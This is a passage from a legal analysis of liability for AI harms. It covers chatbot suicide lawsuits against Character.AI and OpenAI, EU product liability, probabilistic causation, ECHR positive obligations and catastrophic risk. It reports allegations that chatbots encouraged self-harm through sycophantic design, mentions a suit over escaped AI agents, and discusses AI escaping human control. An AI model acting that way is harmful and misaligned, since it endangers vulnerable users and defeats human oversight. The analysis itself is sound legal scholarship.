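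Some countries will therefore probably miss the deadline. An EU directive cannot by itself impose obligations on a private company, so an injured person in a country without a new law would have to sue under the old one. Courts must interpret the old law, as far as its wording allows, in line with the directive.

The new laws may also differ from country to country. Finland and Sweden propose a less demanding threshold for the presumptions than "excessive difficulties", although the directive generally forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own. Reed Smith expects that courts may have to decide whether this is allowed.

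### When is a chatbot a product in the United States?

American product liability is mostly state law, much of it made by judges. According to AI Laws, the influential treatise *Restatement (Third) of Torts* treats physical goods as products, along with other things that people distribute and use in a similar way. Chatbot companies say they provide a service rather than a product. If a court agrees, the claimant can't rely on strict liability and generally has to prove negligence.

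The leading decision so far concerns Sewell Setzer, a Florida teenager who began using Character.AI shortly after he turned 14. The app lets people talk to customisable characters, and he became attached to one based on a heroine from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which runs the app, and Google, where the app's model originated.

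In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would support a claim. Conway accepted that courts do not usually treat words and ideas as products, but Garcia had also complained about the app's features, including the lack of age checks. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes Conway as saying that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". She therefore treated the app as a product for claims about its defects, but not for claims about ideas expressed within it. Conway also let Garcia argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component.

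Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling settled. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) read it as a decision that Character.AI was a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. Both readings are defensible because Conway treated the app as a product, but only when deciding whether the case could continue, and other courts do not have to follow the decision.

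*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, calls the distinction between an app and its ideas "illusory", because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. This is too broad for some features, since a court need not judge anything a character said to decide whether an app should check ages or let users report characters. The criticism is stronger when the alleged defect is a tendency to flatter users or agree with them, because that tendency exists only in what the characters say.

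### Free speech as a defence

Character Technologies also relied on the First Amendment, which protects speech from government interference, including damages awards by courts. According to Goldman's blog, the company mainly invoked its users' right to receive the chatbot's words rather than its own right to publish them.

Judge Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights. But the Free Speech Center reports that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". The free-speech organisation FIRE calls her analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Goldman's blog objects that words strung together are speech by definition, whoever the speaker is.

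That is a good objection to the judge's reasoning, but it would not necessarily defeat the lawsuit, because a requirement to check ages might be constitutional even if the output is speech. A month after Conway's decision, the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites. The First Amendment therefore does not rule out all mandatory age checks online, contrary to what Goldman's blog argued. Chatbots differ from pornography, so the judgment does not settle whether age checks can be required for them.

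No higher court will resolve these issues in Garcia's case because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. No court had yet decided whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death.

### The cases against OpenAI

Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI, was 16 when he died in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT the previous September to help him study, according to Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v. OpenAI*. Besides the four claims about design and warnings, his parents' complaint includes claims for unfair business practices, wrongful death and the harm Adam suffered before he died.

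In a *design defect* claim, the injured person argues that the company should have built the product differently. The Raines argue, for example, that ChatGPT should have ended conversations about self-harm. California has two tests for such claims. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The second test could suit chatbots better, since consumers may not have settled expectations about them, but courts are still working out how either test applies.

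A *failure-to-warn* claim alleges that the company should have told people about a danger it knew or should have known about, even if it left the design unchanged. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off Character.AI if she had known the risks, and Conway found this enough for the claim to proceed. EU law considers both design and warnings in a single test of defectiveness.

A warning may help a parent, but it is unlikely to help a user who has lost touch with reality, and it cannot help someone who never uses the product. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) describes separate state and federal suits over ChatGPT's alleged part in two deaths. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. In April 2026 a judge refused to pause the federal suit, which concerns Soelberg's suicide. Adams's death fits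 a claim about design better than one about warnings, because a message on her son's screen would not have helped her.

A woman is suing OpenAI in Florida over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which she says ChatGPT encouraged. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

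In February 2026 a court order brought twelve of the Californian cases, including the Raines', before one judge in San Francisco. According to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, they all allege that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, was defective. The claimants blame its "sycophantic design", as the National Law Review reports, and say that OpenAI rushed it to market without adequate safety testing. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), published by the Volokh Conspiracy, cites the claimants' own breakdown of eight of the cases. Five concern the deaths of people aged between 16 and 48, only two of whom were under 18. Most of these families therefore cannot rely on a missing age check, the sort of feature that is easiest to separate from the chatbot's words.

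The litigation is at an early stage. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the claimants' cases against OpenAI and Microsoft, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix write that Tech Justice Law expects its October suits to join these cases. The cases were still pending on 1 December, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026).

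Claimants can also bring claims that do not require ChatGPT to be a product. One is negligence, which requires proof of carelessness but can apply to a service. In 2023 the judge overseeing the Californian social media cases rejected the strict product liability claims but allowed negligence claims to continue. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* recounts how, in March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users. The eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October mainly accuse it of making unfounded claims about safety, which also does not require ChatGPT to be a product. California brought its own suit in November over escaped AI agents.

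### The AI LEAD Act

US senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would define AI systems as products under federal law and let people sue developers for defective design, failure to warn and breach of an express warranty, among other grounds. Developers could not use their terms of service to avoid liability, and states could keep stronger protections.

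The bill would bring American law closer to the EU directive, but it defines harm more broadly, to include financial and reputational injury. A rejected job applicant might therefore have a loss the law recognises, though she would still have to prove that the software was defective. Congress has not passed the bill.

### A teenager's death and a rejected application

Suppose the Netherlands has adopted its new law, and a Dutch 16-year-old dies in 2027 after conversations like Adam Raine's with a chatbot released that year. The chatbot is a product, and death is a recognised form of damage. National law determines whether the parents can also claim for their grief. The parents have a good argument that the chatbot was defective, because the developer could foresee that teenagers would confide in it and try to get around its safeguards.

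Causation is likely to be the hardest part to prove, because suicide usually has several causes. If earlier cases have established that this defect typically leads to self-harm, the court will presume causation. If not, and if proof is excessively difficult, the parents need only show that a causal link is likely. The chat history gives them better evidence than most families have, because it records what the chatbot wrote and how their child replied. The developer may argue that the teenager was partly at fault, which can reduce compensation, but its terms and conditions cannot exclude its liability.

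The 55-year-old applicant whom the Rotterdam hiring tool marked down has a much weaker product claim. The tool is a product, and she might even have the provider's own tests as proof of its bias. But her claim fails because the directive does not impose liability for pure economic loss, such as losing the chance of a salary, or for unequal treatment by itself.

She can sue the employer under national discrimination law. Once she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that it did not discriminate. But these rules apply mainly to employers, so the company that built the biased tool may not be liable to her. Derek Mobley's American case against the vendor Workday has got further, because in 2024 the judge accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software.

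She could also get compensation under EU data protection law, including for non-material damage such as distress, if someone processed her data unlawfully and she can show that this harmed her. She could bring this claim against the software company if it handled her data for the employer, but the company would be liable only if it had broken its own data protection duties or ignored the employer's lawful instructions. Selling a biased tool does not necessarily involve either.

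## Which framing reaches diffuse and cumulative harms?

A lawsuit needs a plaintiff with a loss of their own and some evidence of what caused it. Adam Raine's parents have their son's chat history, and Derek Mobley has more than 100 job rejections, but some AI harms leave no such plaintiff.

*Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) sorts AI harms by whose interest suffers. *Individual harm* falls on an identifiable person, such as a woman of colour whom a biased facial recognition system treats worse than other people. *Collective harm* is the sum of such harms across a group, in this case all the people of colour whom the system scans. *Societal harm* damages an interest that everyone shares. A biased system in wide use harms even people it never scans, because everyone has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. Smuha also gives the example of election manipulation,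 which affects even voters who never saw the manipulative messages.

The terms "collective" and "societal" describe who suffers a harm, while "diffuse" and "cumulative" describe how it spreads and builds up. A harm can be diffuse whether it is collective, as when a chatbot makes an illness slightly more common, or societal, as when a chatbot tilts an election.

Smuha gives several reasons why individuals rarely challenge such harms in court. They may not know that an AI system affected them, or may be unable to prove it. Their loss may be too small to justify the cost of suing. They may have consented, for instance to the use of their data, even though a company then uses that data to target somebody else. Many organisations may also have each contributed only a little to the harm.

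Both framings have difficulty reaching diffuse and cumulative harms. The European Court of Human Rights requires a *victim*, someone whom the alleged violation affects personally. In a product liability case, the claimant has to trace her damage to a particular defective product.

### Five thousand extra cases

Suppose a serious illness strikes 100 people per million each year, and a chatbot raises the rate among its users to 110. (The figures are invented.) If the chatbot has 500 million users, 55,000 of them fall ill each year instead of 50,000. Researchers might be confident that the chatbot caused the 5,000 extra cases and still have no idea which of the 55,000 they are.

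If one of the 55,000 sues and nothing distinguishes her from the others, the chance that the chatbot caused her illness is 10 in 110, or about 9 per cent. English and American courts normally require a probability above 50 per cent that the claimant's account is true, and courts in some other countries, including Germany, require more. She and the other 54,999 would all lose, so the company would owe nothing to the 5,000 people it made seriously ill.

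The same calculation works for any product. If the background rate is *b* and the rate among users is *r*, the chance that the product caused a given case is (*r* − *b*) / *r*. This chance exceeds one half only when *r* is more than twice *b*. In this example the rate among users would have to pass 200 per million, so the company could cause 50,000 extra cases a year before any user had a winning claim.

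The EU's new presumptions of causation would not help her, because even the most generous one requires a causal link to be likely. Her claim might also fail at an earlier stage, because the chatbot adds a risk of one in 100,000 a year and a court could decide that the public is not entitled to expect anything safer.

In practice, the extra cases are seldom spread so evenly across users. Suppose they all occur among the 5 per cent who spend hours a day with the chatbot. There are 25 million of these heavy users, and 2,500 would have fallen ill anyway. The extra 5,000 cases bring the total to 7,500, so the chance that the chatbot caused any one of them rises to 67 per cent. Every heavy user who falls ill could then win. The company has the usage data that would reveal this pattern, so a court order to disclose it could decide the case.

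The 9 per cent may also be too low, because the rise from 100 to 110 is a net figure. If the chatbot caused 8,000 cases and prevented 3,000, the total would still be 55,000, but the chatbot would have caused nearly 15 per cent of those cases.

Courts can infer causation from evidence other than statistics. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a man who developed multiple sclerosis soon after a hepatitis B vaccination. Medical research had not established a link between the vaccine and the disease, but the court allowed national judges to infer one from serious, specific and consistent evidence, such as the timing and the absence of any family history. It did not allow them to presume a link whenever certain facts were present. A chat history might provide this kind of evidence in a suicide case, but it would be much less useful for an illness that develops slowly and has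 many causes.

### Paying for a probability

Under *proportional liability*, a company pays each claimant in proportion to the chance that it caused her loss. If each illness costs the patient €100,000, the 5,000 extra cases cost €500 million in total. The table compares three rules.

| Rule | Each of the 55,000 receives | The company pays |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | Nothing | Nothing |
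| Full compensation for everyone who is ill | €100,000 | €5.5 billion |
| Proportional liability | About €9,090 | €500 million |

Only proportional liability makes the company pay for exactly the harm it did. However, it also compensates 50,000 people for an illness the chatbot did not cause, and gives the 5,000 it did harm only a small fraction of their loss. Supporters accept this because the company then has the right incentive to fix the chatbot.

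Some courts have held defendants liable in proportion to the chance that they caused the harm. In 2006 the Dutch Supreme Court decided the case of a man with lung cancer who had smoked for decades and breathed asbestos at work. An expert put the chance that the asbestos was responsible at 55 per cent, and the employer had to pay that share of the damages. The judges assumed that a claim would normally fail if the chance was very small, and 9 per cent might be small enough. Nobody has tested how proportional liability would fit with the new EU directive, which entitles people to full compensation for damage caused by a defective product.

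When harm is cumulative, the claimant may also not know whose product was responsible. In 1980 the California Supreme Court faced this problem with DES, a drug that pregnant women had taken and that caused cancer in some of their daughters decades later. Many companies had made the drug, and the daughters could not tell which one had supplied their mothers. The court let them recover from the manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. That approach would help a claimant who had used several chatbots with the same defect. But there was little doubt that DES had caused the daughters' cancer, and dividing liability by market share would not help a claimant prove that any chatbot had caused a particular illness.

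A collective action lets thousands of people share one set of lawyers and experts, so they can bring claims that would cost more to pursue individually than they are worth. But combining 55,000 claims does not make it more likely that the defendant caused any one claimant's harm. If the court still requires proof for each person, all the claims fail. A collective action for damages would also need proportional liability, or evidence that singles out a group such as the heavy users.

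An order to stop is easier to obtain. Under a 2020 EU directive on representative actions, approved consumer organisations can ask a court to end a breach of certain EU laws, including the AI Act, without proving that any consumer suffered a loss. A consumer organisation could, in principle, sue a chatbot company for breaking the Act without identifying a victim. This partly makes up for the Act giving individuals no right of redress. However, the company must have broken a duty in the Act, and the directive covers only consumers, not the job applicants whom the Rotterdam hiring tool rejects.

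### Pacemakers that might fail

The EU's Court of Justice loosened one requirement of product liability in *Boston Scientific* (2015). The case concerned pacemakers with a component that could gradually deteriorate, so that the battery might run down without warning. The manufacturer had recommended that doctors consider replacing the pacemakers. German health insurers sought to recover what they had paid for operations, but nobody had established that the particular devices removed were faulty.

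The judges held that this was unnecessary. If products in the same group or production series have a *potential* defect, a court may treat each of them as defective. They reasoned that patients who depend on a pacemaker to stay alive are entitled to a very high degree of safety. The cost of an operation to replace the device also counted as damage from personal injury if the operation was necessary to overcome the defect. The recitals of the new directive keep this approach for products such as life-sustaining medical devices, where another product from the same series has already proved defective.

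This reasoning about defects suits AI products better than pacemakers. Two pacemakers from one production line can differ, but everyone who uses the same version of a chatbot is using the same model. If a court finds that the model tends to encourage self-harm, it would make little sense to require the next claimant to prove it again. It is harder to show that the pacemaker judgment applies to chatbots at all, since most people do not depend on a chatbot as a patient depends on a pacemaker. The judgment would be most likely to apply to a chatbot sold as therapy for people at risk of suicide.

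The ruling does little for the 55,000, however. The German insurers knew why the patients had needed surgery, because the manufacturer had warned of a defect and doctors had acted on the warning. In the chatbot example, the defect may be easy to prove, but proof that it caused each person's illness is missing, and *Boston Scientific* does not relax the requirement to prove causation.

### The exception for climate change

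The European Court of Human Rights considered a diffuse and cumulative harm on a much larger scale in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024). Four older women and a Swiss association complained that their government was doing too little about climate change, which exposed them to dangerous heatwaves.

The judges explained why their earlier environmental cases were a poor guide. A person who lives beside a polluting steelworks can point to the source, and the state can order the steelworks to clean up. But greenhouse gases come from countless sources, most of them ordinary activities such as heating and transport. Carbon dioxide is not toxic at normal concentrations, and the harm comes from total emissions. Almost everyone could claim to suffer from it to some degree. If they could all bring cases, the court would end up reviewing policy for the public at large,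 which lawyers call an *actio popularis* and the ECHR does not allow.

The solution was to make it harder for individuals to bring a climate case and easier for associations. An individual has to show both intense exposure to the effects of climate change and a pressing need for personal protection. The judges called this threshold "especially high", and none of the four women met it. An association can bring a case if it is lawfully established, has the purpose of defending the rights of its members or other affected people, and is genuinely qualified to represent them. It does not have to show that any of those people would count as victims. The Swiss association qualified and won, partly because Switzerland had never set a limit on its total emissions through a carbon budget or equivalent.

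Darian Pavli, a judge at the court, defends the arrangement in Verfassungsblog's *KlimaSeniorinnen and its Progeny* (2026). He compares it to a class action, in which people who are each somewhat affected can challenge a serious overall effect. The comparison is fair for access to court, but members of a class action usually have claims of their own, unlike most of the people an association represents in a climate case.

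Later cases suggest that standing remains hard for individuals to obtain. Columbia Law School counts five climate rulings in 2025, and *The ECtHR's Climate Jurisprudence in 2025* (2026) reports that individuals still could not obtain victim status. Strasbourg Observers (2025) reports that in a case about Norwegian oil and gas, two environmental organisations had standing but the individual applicants did not. A separate article on Verfassungsblog notes that individuals now have to produce medical evidence of a diagnosis and its severity.

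An association's claim can fail too. In *Fliegenschnee v. Austria*, decided in November 2025, three people and an environmental organisation wanted Austria to ban the sale of fossil fuels. The judges doubted that the organisation could defend its members' human rights, even though Austrian law recognised it as an environmental organisation (Peters, 2026, *Collective Action in Human Rights Climate Claims*). They also held that states must have an adequate overall framework for cutting emissions but do not owe anyone a particular measure. By analogy, even a successful case about AI might require a government to regulate chatbots but not to ban a feature that flatters users.

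### The land of fires

Nine months after the Swiss judgment, the court had a chance to extend it. For decades, criminal groups, businesses and ordinary residents had illegally dumped, buried and burned waste around Naples and Caserta in southern Italy. The area, known as the *Terra dei Fuochi* or "land of fires", has 2.9 million inhabitants in 90 municipalities. Italian authorities knew about the dumping by the early 1990s, and in 1996 a parliamentary commission reported rising cancer rates. Parliament did not order a systematic survey of contaminated farmland until the end of 2013.

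In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), five associations and a number of residents complained, but the judges refused to hear the associations' complaints. They said the rule for associations in the Swiss case rested on the special features of climate change and applied only in that context. The associations' members could have applied in their own names, and some residents had done so.

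The residents did much better. Italy argued that nobody had proved a causal link between the pollution and any particular applicant's cancer. The judges replied that no such proof was necessary, because the applicants had lived for a long time in municipalities that the state itself had listed as polluted, and that was enough to show a serious and imminent risk to life. Scientific uncertainty did not excuse the government, because it had a duty to investigate the risk. Otherwise a state could escape responsibility by failing to collect the evidence. The court found a violation of the right to life and gave Italy two years to adopt a comprehensive strategy and set up independent monitoring and a public information platform.

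The court also relied on the government's list of municipalities to reject complaints from people who lived outside the listed area or could not show that they had lived in it, although some of them said that their towns were surrounded by listed ones.

### From climate and waste to chatbots

Part of the reasoning in these two cases applies directly to AI. In positive-obligation cases, the European Court of Human Rights finds it enough that reasonable measures "could have had a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm". It does not ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the state's failure. The judges applied that test to climate change, but they took it from earlier cases on other subjects, including the sexual abuse of a schoolgirl in Ireland.

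This changes the result for the chatbot that makes 5,000 people ill. Suppose a government has good evidence of the rise from 100 to 110 and does nothing, although a simple design rule would bring the figure back down. The 9 per cent figure that defeats every product liability claim would not be decisive here, because the rule would have had a real prospect of reducing the harm. The government also could not excuse itself by pointing to other countries that failed to act. A user who had already fallen ill would not have to meet the special threshold for climate victims.

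She might still lose. In *Cannavacciuolo* the residents could not avoid the pollution, whereas a government would argue that anyone can close a chatbot. An added risk of one in 100,000 a year may also be too small to count as a serious threat to life. Even if she won, the judgment would bind the state, not the company.

An association is much less likely to be able to bring the case for her. *Cannavacciuolo* confines the Swiss exception to climate change, and two of the reasons behind that exception are weaker for AI. The judges relied on the irreversible burden that present inaction places on future generations, whereas a company can usually withdraw a harmful chatbot. They also relied on scientific findings, undisputed by any government in the case, from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries governments approve line by line. The nearest equivalent for AI is the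 *International AI Safety Report*, which experts write with the backing of about 30 countries, but governments do not approve its wording this way.

An older exception may suit AI better. People rarely know whether a secret service has tapped their phone, so in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) the court allowed a journalist to challenge a surveillance law without proving that anyone had used it against him. It was enough that the law could affect him and that Russia offered no effective remedy. Someone who cannot find out whether a government's algorithm has scored her is in much the same position. The exception helps less when the harm comes from a private product, because there may be no law or official measure to challenge.

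A shift in a whole electorate is even harder to challenge, since no voter can show that she is worse off than the rest. But the ECHR also guarantees free elections. In July 2025 the court ruled on a complaint by three British politicians that the United Kingdom had not responded properly to Russian interference in its elections. The court accepted that a state may have to act when interference threatens the essence of the right to free elections, but found that the United Kingdom had not violated it. A government might therefore violate the ECHR if it ignored a chatbot's large and deliberate campaign for one candidate, but a slight, unintended bias in the chatbot's answers is unlikely to be serious enough.

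The feasibility study that preceded the Council of Europe's AI convention listed systemic harm as a gap in existing law, and the treaty names democracy and the rule of law as protected interests alongside human rights. Smuha's three examples of societal harm concern democracy, the rule of law and equality, all of which the treaty covers. On paper, the treaty reaches further than the ECHR. But it does not specify who may complain when a state fails to protect an interest that belongs to everybody, and its duties on democracy require states only to "seek to ensure" a result.

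National law can allow a rights claim without an individual victim. Dutch law, for example, lets associations sue to protect general interests. In 2018 a group of Dutch organisations went to court over SyRI, a system that combined government data to flag people who might be committing benefit fraud. The authorities had used it in poorer neighbourhoods, and residents did not know whether it had flagged them. In February 2020 the district court in The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the ECHR, because people could not check how the system worked. The Strasbourg court applies the same article, so its requirement of an individual victim comes from its procedure, not from the rights framing.

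### Harms that appear only in the aggregate

Researchers have begun to measure AI's effects on whole populations. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs studied Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions. They compared it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where early versions of ChatGPT were less useful. Their 2024 paper, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, estimates that activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25 per cent relative to the other sites within six months of ChatGPT's release.

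The comparison makes it hard to attribute the fall to a general decline in online forums. It is more debatable whether the fall is a harm, since the programmers who stopped posting presumably got quicker answers in private. The people who lose out are those who would later have found those answers in public. None of them has had a right interfered with or suffered the kind of damage that product liability covers, and ChatGPT was working as its maker intended. If this is a harm, it is a societal one, and neither framing reaches it through the courts.

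Hause Lin and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), randomly assigned about 2,300 Americans to talk to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. Likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and likely Harris voters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot moved about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points.

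These effects are larger than researchers usually find for television advertisements. But the participants had agreed to a political conversation, and the researchers had instructed the chatbots to persuade them. The study therefore shows what a company or government could do on purpose, but not that any chatbot has changed the result of an election.

Randomised experiments can establish that a chatbot moves opinion on average without showing whether it changed any particular person's mind. A regulator can use that evidence, but a court hearing one voter's case would find it hard to use.

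### Regulating the total

A regulator that could show the rise from 100 to 110 would have a reason to demand a safer design, even if nobody sued and it could not identify the 5,000 people whom the chatbot made ill. But it would first have to learn about the rise, and some of the AI Act's procedures depend on individual cases. For example, a developer reports a serious incident once it learns that its model was involved. Each of the 55,000 illnesses looks as if it might have happened anyway, so none would obviously lead to a report.

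*Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), describes risks that build up through repeated use of lawful products as a blind spot in EU law. It argues that the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and product-safety rules mainly address technical risks, identifiable individual harm and illegal content.

The Digital Services Act comes closer than the other two to dealing with diffuse harm. Articles 34 and 35 require very large online platforms and search engines to assess the *systemic risks* of their services at least once a year and take reasonable measures against them. These risks include illegal content and negative effects on fundamental rights, civic discourse, elections, public health and people's mental well-being. The companies must also assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical effect on these risks.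 Independent auditors check their work every year, and approved researchers can request data to study the risks.

These duties apply even if there is no victim. In December 2024, after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election, the European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over its handling of risks to elections. The duty concerns how the company managed the risk, so the Commission did not need a voter who could prove that a video had changed her vote, and it does not have to prove that TikTok changed the result.

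The Digital Services Act draws on both framings. It takes its list of protected interests largely from human rights and democratic principles, and its method resembles product-safety regulation. The company first judges which risks matter and what to do about them, as it does under the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned advertising records, researchers' access to data and misleading account verification. It is easier to check whether a platform has met those obligations than whether it has done enough to protect public debate.

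The Digital Services Act is a useful model for AI law, but it covers AI only partly. It applies to a chatbot only if the service counts as an online platform or a search engine, which is easier to argue if the chatbot searches the web. The Code of Practice covers harmful manipulation through frontier models only where it is strategic, so it may not cover an unintended slant in a chatbot's answers.

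Smuha looked to environmental law for ways to protect interests that everyone shares. She proposed impact assessments that the public can comment on, an agency to monitor AI's effects on society, and rights to information and access to court that do not depend on individual harm. The Digital Services Act provides for similar assessments and access to data. The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment goes to an authority, but the deployer has no duty to consult the public about it.

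The monitoring agency matters most for cumulative harm. Under the Digital Services Act each company assesses its own service, and under the Code of Practice each developer assesses its own models. If five chatbots lean slightly in the same direction, all five companies could honestly report a negligible risk while the combined effect on voters was large. Somebody has to measure the total and divide the responsibility for reducing it. Climate policy can do this with carbon budgets, because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect whoever emits it. Political influence and flattery have no comparable unit, so an agency could track the total effect on a population long before anyone knew how to set a limit for each company.

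## Which framing reaches catastrophic harms before they happen?

When a harm is diffuse, an authority can collect statistics for a year or two and then demand a safer design. There may be no time for that if someone starts a pandemic with an AI model's help, or if a developer can no longer shut down its own system. So any duty has to bind the developer while experts still dispute whether the harm will happen.

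Human rights law already contains duties to prevent harm before it happens, although judges developed them in cases about gunmen and rubbish tips rather than AI. Product liability has to rely on the developer's fear of a future lawsuit, which is weakest when the possible harm is greatest.

### A gunman and a rubbish tip

Article 2 of the ECHR protects the right to life. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) divides the state's positive obligation into a duty to regulate activities that endanger life and a duty, in some circumstances, to step in to stop a particular threat.

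The duty to step in comes from the case of Ahmet Osman, a London schoolboy. A teacher, Paul Paget-Lewis, became obsessed with him. In 1988 Paget-Lewis shot and wounded Osman and killed his father. The family argued that the police had ignored a series of warnings. In *Osman v. The United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights held that a state violates the right to life if the authorities knew or ought to have known of "a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified individual" and did not take reasonable steps to avoid it. The family lost by 17 votes to 3. According to the Global Health & Human Rights Database's *Osman v. United Kingdom*, they could not point to a decisive moment at which the police should have recognised such a risk.

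The threshold for a "real and immediate" risk is high. Deka Chambers' *Failure to remove claims* (2022) quotes an English appeal judge who read the phrase as meaning "a very high degree of risk". A general warning that some future model might help an unknown person make a pathogen falls far short of that. The European Court of Human Rights has sometimes not required an identified victim, for example when convicts on prison leave committed murder, but the risk must still be real and immediate.

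A government would be in a weaker position, and *Osman* might apply, if its own testers had reported that a particular model due for release next week could guide a novice through making a pathogen. *Fault, knowledge and risk within the framework of positive obligations* argues that what a state "ought to have known" is partly a value judgment, which depends on how heavy a burden the duty would impose and on the causal link between the state's failure and the harm. A court might therefore expect more of a government that could easily have delayed the release than of one that had no power over the developer.

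The duty to regulate dangerous activities suits AI better. Maşallah Öneryıldız lived in a slum beside a rubbish tip in Istanbul. In 1991 an expert report warned that the tip was dangerous. Two years later, methane in the tip exploded and set off a landslide of refuse that killed 39 people, including nine members of his family, as Quimbee's *Öneryildiz v. Turkey* recounts.

The European Court of Human Rights held in 2004 that the right to life covers "any activity, whether public or not" that may endanger life, and above all industrial activities that are dangerous by nature. Turkey had argued that states need not take preventive measures unless a danger is immediate, because otherwise merely living near an airport or a nuclear power station could amount to a violation. Under the ruling, the state must have rules, suited to how dangerous the activity is, for licensing, setting up, operating,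 securing and supervising it. Those rules must require everyone concerned to take practical precautions and include a procedure for finding mistakes. The court also emphasised the public's right to information.

This duty attaches to the activity, so it applies before anyone can say who will be harmed or when. It also covers private companies indirectly, through the state's duty to regulate them. The list of things to regulate would work well as headings for a law on frontier AI. It includes licensing, which the AI Act does not require for frontier models.

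It is less certain that a court would call training an AI model a dangerous activity. Engineers understood how methane explodes, and the 1991 report had described the hazard at that tip. Using a model to make a weapon is a fairly similar hazard, because testers can measure how much the model helps. Loss of control is harder to compare with anything in the case law.

A Finnish case is a closer comparison for misuse. In 2008 a student shot ten people dead at his college. The police had seen his internet posts and interviewed him, but let him keep his gun. The posts contained no specific threat, and the judges accepted in 2020 that the police could not have foreseen an immediate attack. They still found a violation, because guns are so dangerous that the state must keep them from people who may be unfit to have them. A court could apply the same reasoning to a model that gives expert help with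 pathogens to anyone who asks.

But in all these cases people had already died. Someone who complains beforehand has to show that she is personally in danger. In its climate judgment, the Court required a threat to a specific applicant's life that was serious, "sufficiently ascertainable" and reasonably close in time. The state's duty may therefore exist years before a catastrophe, when nobody can yet enforce it.

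### Threats that a state can foresee

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, also protects the right to life. A committee of independent experts monitors compliance with it and publishes *general comments* on what its articles mean. These carry weight with courts but do not bind governments.

The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018, requires states to protect life against "reasonably foreseeable threats", including threats from private companies. This test is easier to meet than one that requires a real and immediate risk. A state can also violate the right to life even if nobody dies. But as in Strasbourg, the measures required must not place a disproportionate burden on the state.

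The comment does not discuss general-purpose AI, but several of its passages are relevant. States should have contingency plans for disasters, including "massive cyberattacks" that disrupt essential services. They should not develop autonomous weapons unless they have established that using them would be lawful. They must also take "all necessary measures" to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, including to groups and individuals. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, this duty to stop their spread would give a lawyer a much stronger basis for argument than a general duty of care, but the comment has no comparable passage on loss of control.

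The UN Human Rights Committee addressed catastrophic risk as early as 1984, when it described even the design and testing of nuclear weapons as among the greatest threats to the right to life. Governments continued to design and test these weapons for years, which suggests that such a statement achieves little by itself.

### From precaution to a duty to regulate AI

The most complete argument on the rights side comes from three law professors in Hong Kong. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI that might threaten human existence. Their reasoning has five steps:

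1. Advanced AI might escape human control and end human life. Experts disagree about whether this threat is real.
2. Under the *precautionary principle*, states may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible damage.
3. That principle is part of general international law, and it extends beyond the environment to public health and dangerous technologies.
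4. Human rights bodies have made precaution part of the right to life.
5. States must therefore assess the threat from AI and regulate it, even when private companies build the systems.

The classic version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the UN's 1992 environment conference. Druzin and colleagues compare AI today with climate change in the early 1990s, when small island states were asking for action before the science was settled. A diplomat from Vanuatu said at the time that the proof, when it came, would kill them.

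Step 3 is the most doubtful. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle, and the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued a year later that it applied only to the environment. Support has grown since then. In 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that states "must apply the precautionary approach" to greenhouse gases that pollute the sea, though this ruling also concerns the environment.

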